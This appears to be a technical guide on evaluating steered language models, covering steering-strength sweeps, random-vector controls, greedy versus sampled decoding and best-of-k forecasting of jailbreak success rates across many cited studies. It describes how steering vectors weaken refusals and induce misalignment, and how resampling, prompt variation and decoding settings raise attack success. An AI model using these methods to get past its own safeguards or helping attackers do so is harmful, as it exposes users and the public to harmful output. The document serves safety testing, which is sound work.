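A sweep should keep everything except α fixed, including the layers and token positions. Li and colleagues steered one layer per model. To choose it, they steered each layer in turn at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 and looked for a strong effect on harmless prompts. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 7B and layer 46 of 64 in Qwen 32B. The choice of layer affects safety as well as usefulness. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors weakened Llama3-8B's refusals most at layer 15 of 32 and much less in the late layers.

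Steering several layers at once makes the total steering strength harder to judge. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3.5-27B answer harmful requests by steering layers 22 to 25. When they steered only layers 24 and 25, the effect almost disappeared, and they concluded that steering higher layers doesn't cause it. But each added vector stays in the residual stream, so steering two layers instead of four also roughly halves the total strength, which might explain the result equally well. A fair comparison of layers would keep the total strength constant.

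The token positions can matter just as much, so it is a problem that the preprint by Li and colleagues is unclear about whether they steered the prompt or the tokens after it. A model computes the first token of its reply from the activation at the preceding token. Steering only the reply's tokens therefore can't affect the first one, so "Sorry" remains as likely an opening as before. Steering only the prompt can change the first token, but it affects the rest of the reply only indirectly.

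Chat software adds to the confusion by putting formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the reply. If "after the prompt" includes those tokens, steering can change the opening of the reply after all. Someone who repeated the sweep with the wrong positions could get a curve that differs at every α and wrongly blame the vector or the model.

The four studies differ in all these respects:

| Study | Layers steered | Tokens steered | Strengths |
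|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One | Unclear in the preprint | −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector |
| Korznikov and colleagues | One | Prompt and reply, except special formatting tokens | 0.5 to 2 times the average activation length |
| Cao and colleagues | Four in the main test on Qwen3.5-27B | Prompt and the first few tokens of the reply | 1 to 5 times the vector |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | One | Prompt, or only its last token in some tests | Up to 200 times the vector |

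### What theory predicts

Knowing the likely shape of the curve helps in choosing which strengths to test. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out this shape for a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Every token in its vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept, and the steering vector is the difference in means between contexts that contain the target concept and contexts that don't.

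In this model, each token z has a score M(z), which is its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability in contexts without it. The steered probability of z is then proportional to

p(z) × e^(αM(z))

where p(z) is the token's probability without steering. As α grows, the model favours tokens with higher scores. A token gains probability as long as its score is above the model's current average, but that average keeps rising, so most tokens eventually fall behind it and lose probability again.

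An example with three invented scores shows the pattern:

| Opening token | M(z) | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| "Sure" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| "Here" | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

"Sure" becomes more likely at first, peaks near α = 1 and then declines. Only the token with the highest score keeps rising.

The theory makes three further predictions:

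- The probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve as α increases.
- Steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The loss grows with α² near zero, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the damage, whichever sign α has.
- At extreme strengths, the steering vector drowns out the prompt, and the model produces the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. The team proved this last result for standard transformers as well.

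Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models. The probabilities of individual tokens usually rose and fell as expected, and steering in either direction made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The S-shaped curve appeared less reliably, and in their appendix they call that prediction only "partially verified". Some of the mismatch came from the judge, a language model that counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil. Giving the judge more precise instructions removed much of this false signal.

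These predictions suggest how the ASR might change with α, though none of them is about the ASR itself. If a vector pushes a model away from refusal, harmful answers should become more common as α rises, then rarer as the text becomes incoherent. The ASR would then peak at an intermediate strength, and a tester who assumed a straight line could miss the most dangerous strengths.

### How a coarse grid misses the peak

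Cao and colleagues found such a hump while studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests, and used the average difference in activations as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model made it answer harmful requests unrelated to code.

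They tested several strengths on 313 harmful requests and counted a reply only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent:

| α | Coherent harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2.5 | 37.38% |
| 3 | 12.78% |
| 5 | 0% |

At α = 5, only 4 of the 313 replies passed the coherence threshold, so the 0% doesn't mean the model had become safe again.

A tester who tried only strengths 1, 3 and 5 would have reported a maximum of 12.78%, about a third of the rate at 2.5. With only 1 and 5, the tester would have concluded that the vector was almost harmless. The rate could be even higher at a strength between the ones tested.

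Testing in two passes reduces this risk. The tester first spaces the strengths evenly across the range, then adds more on both sides of the highest ASR and around the point where coherence begins to fall. If the highest ASR is at the end of the range, the range may be too short to include the peak. For example, Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors on one harmful request and found that Llama3-8B gave the most harmful replies at a relative strength of 2, the highest they tried, so the peak could be beyond it. For Falcon3-7B, the peak was at 1. The highest of several noisy results also tends to overstate the true rate, so the strength that produced it needs a fresh test.

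The same experiments show why a claim about steering should state the steering strength. Cao and colleagues conclude that their steering vectors cause more misalignment than the fine-tuning they came from, but this was true only when they amplified the vectors. In the main comparison, at α = 3, the misalignment rate was 23.32% for the steered model and 19.81% for the fine-tuned one. At α = 1, which adds the average change from fine-tuning once at each steered layer, the steered model's rate was only 0.32%.

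The 23.32% also differs from the 12.78% measured in the sweep for the same model at α = 3, so α alone was not enough to identify the result. Another setting may have differed, since the paper lists the settings for each experiment separately.

### Choosing the range

The range should cover every strength that users can reach, with some margin above the planned setting. Testing far past the strength at which the text breaks down adds little. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding that limit first, then choosing the α below it that gives the strongest intended effect with an acceptable loss of quality. This is a sensible way to choose a useful strength, but it leaves out refusals, so the developer still has to check the ASR across the same range.

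The sweep should include α = 0, with the steering software switched on. At that setting, the replies should match those from the unsteered model, apart from small rounding differences that can affect greedy decoding. If they don't, the software is changing something besides the steering strength.

Negative strengths are worth testing even if nobody plans to use them. If the ASR rises on one side of zero and falls on the other, the vector's direction probably matters. If it rises on both sides, steering may be disrupting the model regardless of direction. A model that refuses nearly everything at α = 0 has little room to improve, so a flat curve on one side can mean that the ASR has reached its minimum. Testing negative strengths is also useful because it's easy to subtract the two averages in the wrong order when computing a vector, and the developer would then deploy the opposite of what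 they intended.

### Four measurements at each strength

The ASR is hard to interpret without also measuring the false refusal rate, the intended benefit and the coherence of the text. The table gives the most likely interpretation of some common patterns.

| ASR | False refusals | Coherence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The model resists these attacks better |
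| Falls | Rise | Steady | The model refuses more of everything |
| Falls | Any change | Falls | The text is breaking down |
| Rises | Fall | Steady | Steering has weakened refusal in general |
| Rises | Steady | Steady | The harm doesn't show up on harmless requests |

A developer who checks only false refusals would miss the last pattern. The intended benefit shows which strengths are worth considering. If a JSON vector stops improving the format at α = 1, for example, the developer has no reason to accept a higher ASR at α = 1.5.

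The ASR also depends on how incoherent replies are counted. Korznikov and colleagues count them as safe, while Li and colleagues leave them out of the denominator. The two rules give very different results when many replies are incoherent. If 100 replies at a high α include 15 harmful ones, 15 safe ones and 70 that make no sense, the ASR is 15% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Reporting all three counts at each strength lets readers apply either rule.

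Ordinary ability tests are a poor substitute for reading the replies. Li and colleagues tested their steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They describe the scores as virtually unchanged, but Llama 7B's MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 51.1% in one setting, and Qwen 7B's rose from 46.1% to 58.4% in another. Steering is unlikely to have taught Qwen 7B anything. More plausibly, it changed how the model presented its answers.

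The TriviaQA results are odd in the opposite way, because each of the four Qwen models kept the same score, to one decimal place, under every vector and strength listed. Steering might have had no effect on those answers, or it might not have been working in that test. Comparing a few steered and unsteered replies would have shown which. A multiple-choice exam can also miss a breakdown in longer text, because the model needs to produce only one letter. Testers should judge coherence from the replies to the attacks instead.

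### Random vectors as a control

If a JSON vector raises the ASR, the cause could be its particular direction or the size of the change it makes to the activations. To find out which, the tester can replace it with random vectors of the same length, at the same layers, token positions and strengths.

Korznikov and colleagues showed that steering strength can matter a lot. They steered each model with 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, as it answered the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests with greedy decoding. In the first version of their paper, 17% of Llama3-8B's replies and 10% of Qwen2.5-7B's were harmful, as judged by a language model. The team checked 100 replies that the judge had marked as harmful and found that 94 of them were harmful.

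In the abstract of the first version, random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. In the abstract of the revised version, for ICLR 2026, the range is 1% to 13%. Weaker steering seems to be the main reason for the change. The main tests in the first version applied steering a third of the way through the model, at relative strengths of 1.5 and 2. Those in the revised version applied it halfway through, at strengths of 0.5 to 0.75, chosen to preserve the models' MMLU scores. Because the layer also changed, strength may not account for the whole difference.

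The top of the earlier range, 27%, may not be an average either, because in the first version it is the rate for one category of request, malware and hacking, on Llama3-8B. The lower range is a better guide for developers, who are unlikely to deploy a vector that badly damages the model.

Even at lower steering strengths, the results varied a lot between vectors. In an additional test in the first version, 387 of 1,000 random vectors made Llama3.1-8B give harmful answers to at least five of the 100 requests. Vectors that worked on one category of request were barely more likely than others to work on a different category. The result of a control with one random vector and a handful of requests could therefore depend heavily on which vector and requests were chosen.

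About twenty random vectors make a reasonable control. If the developer's vector were no more harmful than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving a higher ASR than all of 19 random vectors. The random vectors' average ASR also helps separate the effect of the vector's direction from the effect of the size of the push. Suppose the JSON vector gives an ASR of 15% and the unsteered model 2%. If the random vectors average 3%, the problem is mainly the JSON vector's direction, and a better vector might solve it. If they average 13%, most of the problem is the size of the push, and lowering α would probably help more.

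Korznikov and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can often label. On one harmful request, these features produced harmful answers 2 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did. Steering with a feature labelled "brand identity" produced harmful answers to 49 of the 100 requests, though at a very high relative strength of 2. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 with the refusal direction, so ranking features by cosine similarity would not have identified them either. They also showed that an attacker who controls the steering can weaken refusals across many kinds of harmful request.

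One weakness of random vectors as a control is that they don't resemble the vectors developers build. For a closer comparison, Cao and colleagues used the same procedure to make vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code, and these did not cause a comparable rise in harmful answers. For a JSON vector, a similar control might be a vector for another harmless format, scaled to the same length.

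Li and colleagues didn't test random vectors, so some of the changes they measured may come from the size of the perturbation rather than its direction. But the effect reverses at negative strengths, which suggests that direction explains much of it, since a general disturbance would not usually lower the ASR when the strength has one sign and raise it when the strength has the other.

### Rules that vary the strength

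Some steering methods don't use a constant α. The JSON rule of Stolfo and colleagues, for example, moves each activation h along the steering direction u by c = z̄ − h·u, so that it reaches the target value z̄. Suppose z̄ is 2.24 and three tokens have h·u values of 0, 2.24 and 4.48. Their coefficients are 2.24, 0 and −2.24, so the rule pushes the first token towards JSON, leaves the second unchanged and pushes the third away. The average coefficient is zero, although two of the three tokens receive a large push.

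A tester can still run a sweep by multiplying the whole rule by a number k:

c = k(z̄ − h·u)

Setting k = 0 applies no steering, k = 0.5 moves each activation halfway to the target, and k = 1 applies the original rule. Values above 1 overshoot the target. The horizontal axis of the curve is then k, and the tester should report the average and largest absolute values of c at each point. Dividing these by the average activation length makes them comparable with the relative strengths in other studies.

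The coefficients depend on the prompt, so the tester should record them for the harmful requests. A request that already looks like JSON has a higher h·u, so the rule may push it less than a request in plain prose. An attacker can therefore partly control the steering strength by changing the wording. Even if the average coefficient is low on everyday prompts, the coefficient on an attack may be high.

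Other methods switch steering on and off. The defence in *Chain of Risk* steers only when a prompt's activations look unsafe. If a defence triggers on 40 of 100 harmful prompts, raising α can only affect those 40. A flat curve might mean that the steering is weak or that it rarely switches on. Reporting the ASR separately for prompts that did and didn't trigger steering distinguishes these cases. Cao and colleagues instead switch steering off partway through the reply. In one of their experiments, α was 3 for the prompt and the next three decoding steps, and zero after that.

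The theory of steering strength gives a reason to expect more rules of this kind. In the simplified model, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so no constant α is best for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite several methods that adjust the strength automatically, including one by Cheng and colleagues that moves activations into a chosen region. Such rules might reduce unnecessary steering on harmless prompts, but they could also steer most strongly on harmful ones.

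Random controls also work for these rules. For the JSON rule, the tester still computes c from h·u but adds it along a random unit vector. The same formula then sets the size of the push in both cases, so a difference in ASR is more likely to come from the direction.

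## Greedy and sampled decoding

Testers who sweep the steering strength usually fix the decoding policy, often to greedy decoding because its outputs are nearly repeatable. Most products sample their replies, and a user who doesn't like one reply can ask for another. Researchers disagree about how much danger a greedy test misses, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing rates that count attempts differently.

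### Three ways to count repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one response to a given prompt is harmful, for a fixed steered configuration and decoding policy. The one-shot rate for that prompt is p.

If an attacker draws k responses and needs only one harmful one, the attack fails only when all k are harmless. Each is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the responses are independent, all k are harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, so

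best-of-k rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a success requires every response to be harmful, independence gives

all-of-k rate = p^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 3, the one-shot rate is 20%, the best-of-3 rate is 48.8% and the all-of-3 rate is 0.8%.

Independence means that the outcome of one response doesn't change the chances for the next. The assumption is reasonable when the software samples each response from the same prompt in a new conversation. It fails when the attempts share a conversation, because earlier refusals then become part of the prompt. It also fails if the provider tightens its filters after the first few suspicious messages.

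The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over many goals, and p differs between them, so the tester has to apply the formula to each goal before averaging.

### Two models with the same one-shot rate

Two hypothetical models show why the order matters. Model A always responds harmfully to a fifth of the prompts and never to the others. Model B responds harmfully to each prompt with probability 0.2.

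| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-10 rate | 20% | 89% |
| All-of-10 rate | 20% | 0.00001% |
| Greedy rate | 20% | Possibly 0% |

Retrying doesn't help an attacker against Model A. Against Model B, each try independently has a 20% chance of success, so an attacker who makes ten tries per goal succeeds at least once on about 89% of goals (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). A test that samples only one response per prompt can't distinguish the two models.

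Greedy decoding could make Model B look safe. Suppose that for every prompt, the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.8, which leads to a refusal, and "Sure" with probability 0.2, which leads to a harmful answer. Greedy decoding always picks "Sorry", so the greedy ASR is 0%.

Greedy decoding can also overstate the success rate of a single sampled attempt. If steering raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.6, greedy decoding picks it every time and the greedy ASR rises to 100%, although only 60% of sampled responses are harmful. The greedy ASR is still almost exactly correct for an attacker with ten tries, who succeeds 99.99% of the time.

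Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the more likely kind of response. If the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.4, and "Sure" or "Here" with probability 0.3 each, greedy decoding produces a refusal, even though 60% of sampled replies open by agreeing. In their safety analysis, Joshi and colleagues define the greedy output as the most probable complete response. This is not quite right, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which can lead to a less probable response overall. In their own experiments on maths and common-sense questions, the greedy chain of reasoning was often less probable than other chains the model could produce.

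### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a real case in which two attacks looked very different partly because of how researchers counted attempts. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, the standard gradient attack.

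Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses for each goal, eight at each of 49 decoding settings. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a judge decided whether it counted. GCG adjusted its prompt for 500 steps and generated one response from the final version. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 31% is the rate for a single response.

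A 1% chance of a harmful response per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the prompts it produced along the way. They don't show that GCG would then have won. GCG also makes many thousands of model calls before it produces its one response, so it may have used more computation in total.

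### The same requests at 49 decoding settings

The team then tested whether the decoding settings mattered once the number of attempts was equal. They used the same 100 harmful requests and the same 49 settings, which vary temperature, top-k and top-p, but drew 49 responses from each one. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original study had stopped at 1.0.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose as temperature, k or p increased.

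The two results are compatible because, at higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more of the prompts that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Suppose, for example, that at a low temperature one of five prompts always succeeds and the other four never do. At a higher temperature, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the others 5% each. The one-shot rate is 20% at both temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rises from 20% to 94%.

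Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding settings don't raise the ASR by themselves, and that the gain comes from combining varied output with many attempts. This fits the 13B results well, but on Llama 2 7B Chat the one-shot ASR also rose noticeably with temperature. On that model, a higher temperature seems to have made individual responses more likely to be harmful too.

### Resampling as a baseline

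If retrying is this effective, some elaborate jailbreaks may succeed because of it. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this with 160 requests from a survey by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreak methods and gave each about 50 tries per request. They sent each request in plain words, drew 50 responses at temperature 2.0, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In the survey, the best method reached 88% on Llama 2, and many of the others were below 60%.

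The comparison is suggestive, but the two teams used different judges. The main text also gives the target as Llama 2 7B Chat, while an appendix mentions the 13B model for these requests. Many of the requests are not very harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the survey's political activities category against OpenAI's usage policy, they found only one whose answer would clearly violate it. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how often the model caused harm. It is more useful for comparison with the jailbreaks, which were tested on the same mild requests.

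The team recommends that anyone reporting a best-of-k rate for a new jailbreak first show that the jailbreak beats k plain requests. Testers of a steered model should run the same baseline with and without steering. Suppose steering raises p from 0 to 0.02 for every goal. A greedy test would probably find nothing, and a one-shot test on 100 goals would find about two successes, which are easy to dismiss. With 50 tries per goal, the ASR would be 64%, compared with 0% for the unsteered model.

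### The dispute over greedy tests

Joshi and colleagues argue that safety tests that use greedy decoding create an "illusion of robustness". They describe tests that combine requests from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and similar collections with role-play versions of the same requests. Some versions also include a statement that a safety team will audit the model's answers, or that nobody will see them. The tests use both greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0 with top-p 0.9, drawing up to 32 responses per prompt.

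Their main table compares one greedy response with eight sampled ones. It doesn't include the harmful response rate for a single sample, but we can calculate a range for it. If 32% of prompts drew at least one harmful response in eight, then between an eighth and all of the responses to those prompts were harmful, which is between 4% and 32% of all sampled responses. The last column gives this range for each model.

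| Model | Greedy ASR | Best-of-8 ASR | Possible one-shot ASR when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 9.4–75% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 8.8–70% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 6.9–55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 5.6–45% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 5.0–40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 4.0–32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 3.5–28% |

For six of the seven models, the greedy ASR lies within the possible range for sampling. DeepSeek-R1-Distill falls outside it by half a percentage point, which rounding could explain. The whole increase in the table could therefore come from taking eight tries instead of one, with sampled responses being no more dangerous than greedy ones.

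Joshi and colleagues also claim that greedy testing misses more of the risk in stronger models. In the last five rows, the gap between the greedy and best-of-8 rates is nearly constant, at 25 to 27 points. But the share of the best-of-8 rate that the greedy test misses rises from 45% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because the greedy rate falls.

These numbers may not be ordinary measurements. The table's caption introduces its findings with "In our simulations". A figure caption also says that many of the models reach 10–30% with 16 or 32 responses, but the table shows all but one model above 30% with eight, and the best-of-k rate can't fall as k grows. It is safer to read the numbers as an illustration. The paper's basic argument doesn't depend on them, because the best-of-k formula implies that a greedy test can miss harmful responses that an attacker would find by retrying.

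Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers don't need to report the temperature. They replayed jailbreak prompts from four automated attacks, including PAIR and TAP, against five open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

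They also varied the temperature while the attacks were searching for prompts. This had no systematic effect for the smaller models, but for the 70-billion-parameter model the ASR rose mildly with temperature, again by at most 18 points.

The advice not to report temperature goes too far. Eighteen points is a larger change than steering usually made to the ASR on plain requests in the sweep by Li and colleagues. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a pattern, because the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. The choice of prompts also matters, because an attack keeps those that have already succeeded. Many of them probably had a high p to begin with, which extra randomness could easily lower.

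Monteuuis and colleagues also propose an all-of-k rate, which in their main results requires up to ten harmful verdicts in a row from the judge on the same response. This measures the judge's consistency, not what the target model does when someone tries again. When they removed the randomness from the judge, the all-of-10 rate equalled the one-shot rate. When building attacks, they instead apply the rule to fresh responses and keep a prompt only if every response is harmful. That version measures how reliable a prompt is for an attacker, but it is a poor measure of risk for a developer, because one harmful answer is usually enough to do damage.

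### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies count responses. Joshi and colleagues compare one response with eight, while Monteuuis and colleagues compare one with one. Chouldechova and colleagues measured both one-shot and best-of-49 rates on the same prompts. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed nearly flat while the best-of-49 rate rose.

Some results don't fit this explanation. The one-shot rate rose with temperature on Llama 2 7B Chat. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the success rate of the LAA attack rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1 on a model with no special persona. If LAA stops at the first harmful answer, extra tries may account for part of that rise.

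Temperature seems to matter less where attacks already succeed most of the time. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested three attacks on reasoning-based safeguards at temperatures from 0 to 1.6 and found that success rates, most of them already high, changed only marginally. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that a higher temperature raised the ASR of most models. It calls Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct "markedly temperature-fragile", although that model's ASR rose only from 87.4% to 90.1%. An ASR that high has little room to rise, whereas an ASR of 2% can increase many times over. Developers therefore have the most reason to repeat a test with sampling when their steered model refuses nearly everything under greedy decoding.

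Temperature can also change how two versions of a model compare. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* gave a model different personas and attacked each one. Under the LAA attack, success rates differed most between personas at temperature 0 and converged as the temperature rose. Under AutoDAN, they were close together at temperature 0 and moved apart as it rose. Steering changes a model's activations instead of its prompt, so the result may not carry over exactly. But it gives some reason to expect that the gap between a steered and an unsteered model will depend on temperature, and that a higher temperature may widen the gap under some attacks and narrow it under others.

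### Top-k and top-p settings

Two products that sample at temperature 1 can carry very different risks if they remove unlikely tokens differently. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) searched for harmful responses that a model could produce under each decoding rule. With top-k sampling, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time for every value of k tested, consistently more often than with top-p.

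The likely reason is that top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model is more confident, while top-k always keeps the same number. Suppose "Sorry" has probability 0.95, "Sure" 0.03 and "Here" 0.02. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only "Sorry", so every reply opens with it. Top-k sampling with k = 2 also keeps "Sure", which then opens about 3% of replies. If "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer, the best-of-50 rate is 0% under top-p and about 79% under top-k. The search results don't measure these rates, because a search can find a response that ordinary users would rarely see.

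Under top-p sampling, steering can change the result abruptly. With a cutoff of 0.9, "Sorry" remains the only possible token when steering lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.91. At 0.89, it no longer reaches the cutoff alone, so "Sure" also becomes possible. A tester who saw no harmful replies at one steering strength could therefore see them at a slightly higher one.

### Varying the prompt under greedy decoding

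Serving a model with greedy decoding does not prevent best-of-k attacks. If the output is perfectly repeatable, sending the same prompt 50 times gives the attacker only one distinct reply, but the attacker can change the prompt slightly each time and get a greedy reply to each version.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack built on this idea. It makes many random variations of one harmful request, for example by changing the letters or capitalisation, and stops when one works. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-k rate is meaningful only if the attempts differ, and that the difference must come from the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defences. Greedy decoding removes most of that randomness but still allows the prompt to vary.

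Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats the two sources as separate budgets, with N variations of the prompt and M responses to each. For one goal, the success rate is

1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N

where p is now the probability of a harmful response to one particular variation. Suppose that a tenth of all variations always get a harmful answer and the others never do, which is what perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would produce. Sending one random variation ten times succeeds 10% of the time. Sending ten different variations once each succeeds 65% of the time, because 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

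For a fixed total number of responses, trying new variations of a prompt is never worse on average than repeating an old one. But Biroli reports that attacks can use computing power more efficiently by drawing more than one response per variation. A tester should report the number of variations and the number of responses per variation separately, because "100 attempts" could mean 100 prompts or one prompt sent 100 times.

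### Variation at temperature 0

Greedy decoding often isn't repeatable, because rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere have written software that prevents this by always adding numbers in the same order, but it usually runs more slowly. It also doesn't help if the provider switches to a different version of the model under the same name.

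Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much replies vary at temperature 0 by sending two commercial models each of 20 harmless prompts ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching replies 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. The variation also depended on the prompt. Two replies can differ in a single word and mean the same thing, so these figures don't measure how often a model would switch between refusing and complying.

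The experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues come closer to answering that question. Some of their 49 settings used top-k sampling with k = 1, which is the same as greedy decoding because only one token remains. All 49 responses to a prompt should have been identical, so the prompt's success rate should have been either 0% or 100%. Some prompts had rates in between, which means the verdict on the response changed from run to run. The team suspects the causes were splitting the model across several graphics processors and using a less precise number format. One pair of outputs they print differs by only a few words.

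Steering could make this problem worse at some strengths. If the most probable opening is "Sorry" at α = 0 and "Sure" at α = 1.5, and their probabilities change gradually, the two must be nearly tied somewhere in between. Greedy results near that strength could vary between runs, so it makes sense to run each prompt a few times and report its share of harmful responses.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish between getting the same text every time and getting the same distribution of text, which they call distributional reproducibility. A sampled ASR needs only the same distribution, so another team should find similar rates even if none of its responses match the originals.

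### Estimating best-of-k from stored responses

Testers don't have to run a separate experiment for each value of k. If they draw n responses to a prompt and s of them are harmful, they can calculate how often a random group of k would contain at least one harmful response:

best-of-k estimate = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses this formula, which researchers had earlier applied to computer programs written by language models.

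For example, suppose 2 of 50 responses are harmful and k = 10. The estimate is

1 − (40 × 39) / (50 × 49) ≈ 36%

With the observed rate of 4%, the best-of-k formula gives 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. This estimate is slightly too low on average because the formula is concave in p, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If s of the n stored responses are harmful, the all-of-k estimate is C(s, k) / C(n, k), which is zero here because there are fewer than ten harmful responses. A tester who stores 50 responses per goal can report every best-of-k rate up to k = 50 from that one dataset.

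### Forecasting larger budgets

The stored-response formula only covers as many attempts as there are collected responses, but an attacker with a script may make thousands. Estimating p for each goal and extrapolating with 1 − (1 − p)^k gives misleading results for goals with no observed successes. Suppose each response for a goal has a 0.3% chance of being harmful (p = 0.003). There is a 74% chance that 100 responses include no harmful one. The tester would then estimate p as zero and predict that the attack will never work, although it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

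Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how p varies across all the goals together. They assume that the values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If many goals have a small but nonzero p, the fitted curve allows for the successes that the test hasn't yet seen. At large budgets, the share of goals that have never succeeded then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

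ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^b

Here n is the number of attempts per goal in the test, N is the larger number to forecast, and b is the fitted exponent. If the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts and b = 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. A larger b means that attacks succeed on the remaining goals in fewer attempts, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

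The team tested the method on 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per goal to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For the worst combination of attack, model and judge, their average error was about 6 points. When random text variations were used against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate according to one judge was 92.6%. The team predicted 89.4%, and the obvious method predicted 77.2%.

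They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text variations succeeded less often on one attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained model, but overtook it by 15 attempts. A developer who tried each attack only once would have misjudged which was more effective over repeated attempts.

It is less clear how many attempts such forecasts can cover. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had already fitted a power law to its results, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why a power law appears at all. If each independent attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The average over many goals falls more slowly because the goals with the smallest p take the most attempts to achieve. The shape of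 the curve at large k therefore depends on the goals for which attempts almost never succeed, and their success rates are the hardest to measure.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that the attack success rate approaches 100% as a power law for weak attacks and exponentially, which is faster, for strong ones. Biroli disputes both predictions. In his model the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, so no single power law holds. He also suggests that the apparent exponential phase may come from using a limited set of goals. In a test with 100 goals, after enough attempts, all the remaining failures belong to the hardest goal and therefore fall exponentially. A larger set would probably contain harder goals, which would delay the exponential phase.

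Biroli fitted his model to five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. He reports that it extrapolates from 100 variations to 10,000 and predicts the ASR at temperatures other than the one used for fitting. In simplified notation, the probability of a harmful response is

p = e^−(B₁ + B₂/T)

where B₁ is a barrier that depends on the request, B₂ is an additional barrier that depends on the variation, and T is the temperature.

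The formula makes p rise with temperature for every prompt, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that p fell for many of their prompts. It also makes p approach zero as T approaches zero, which would mean that greedy decoding almost never gives a harmful answer. Biroli set the noise so that the typical rate of harmful responses was between 1% and 5%, and the formula is more plausible at those rates than for prompts that usually produce a harmful response. It shouldn't be used to predict a greedy result from a sampled one.

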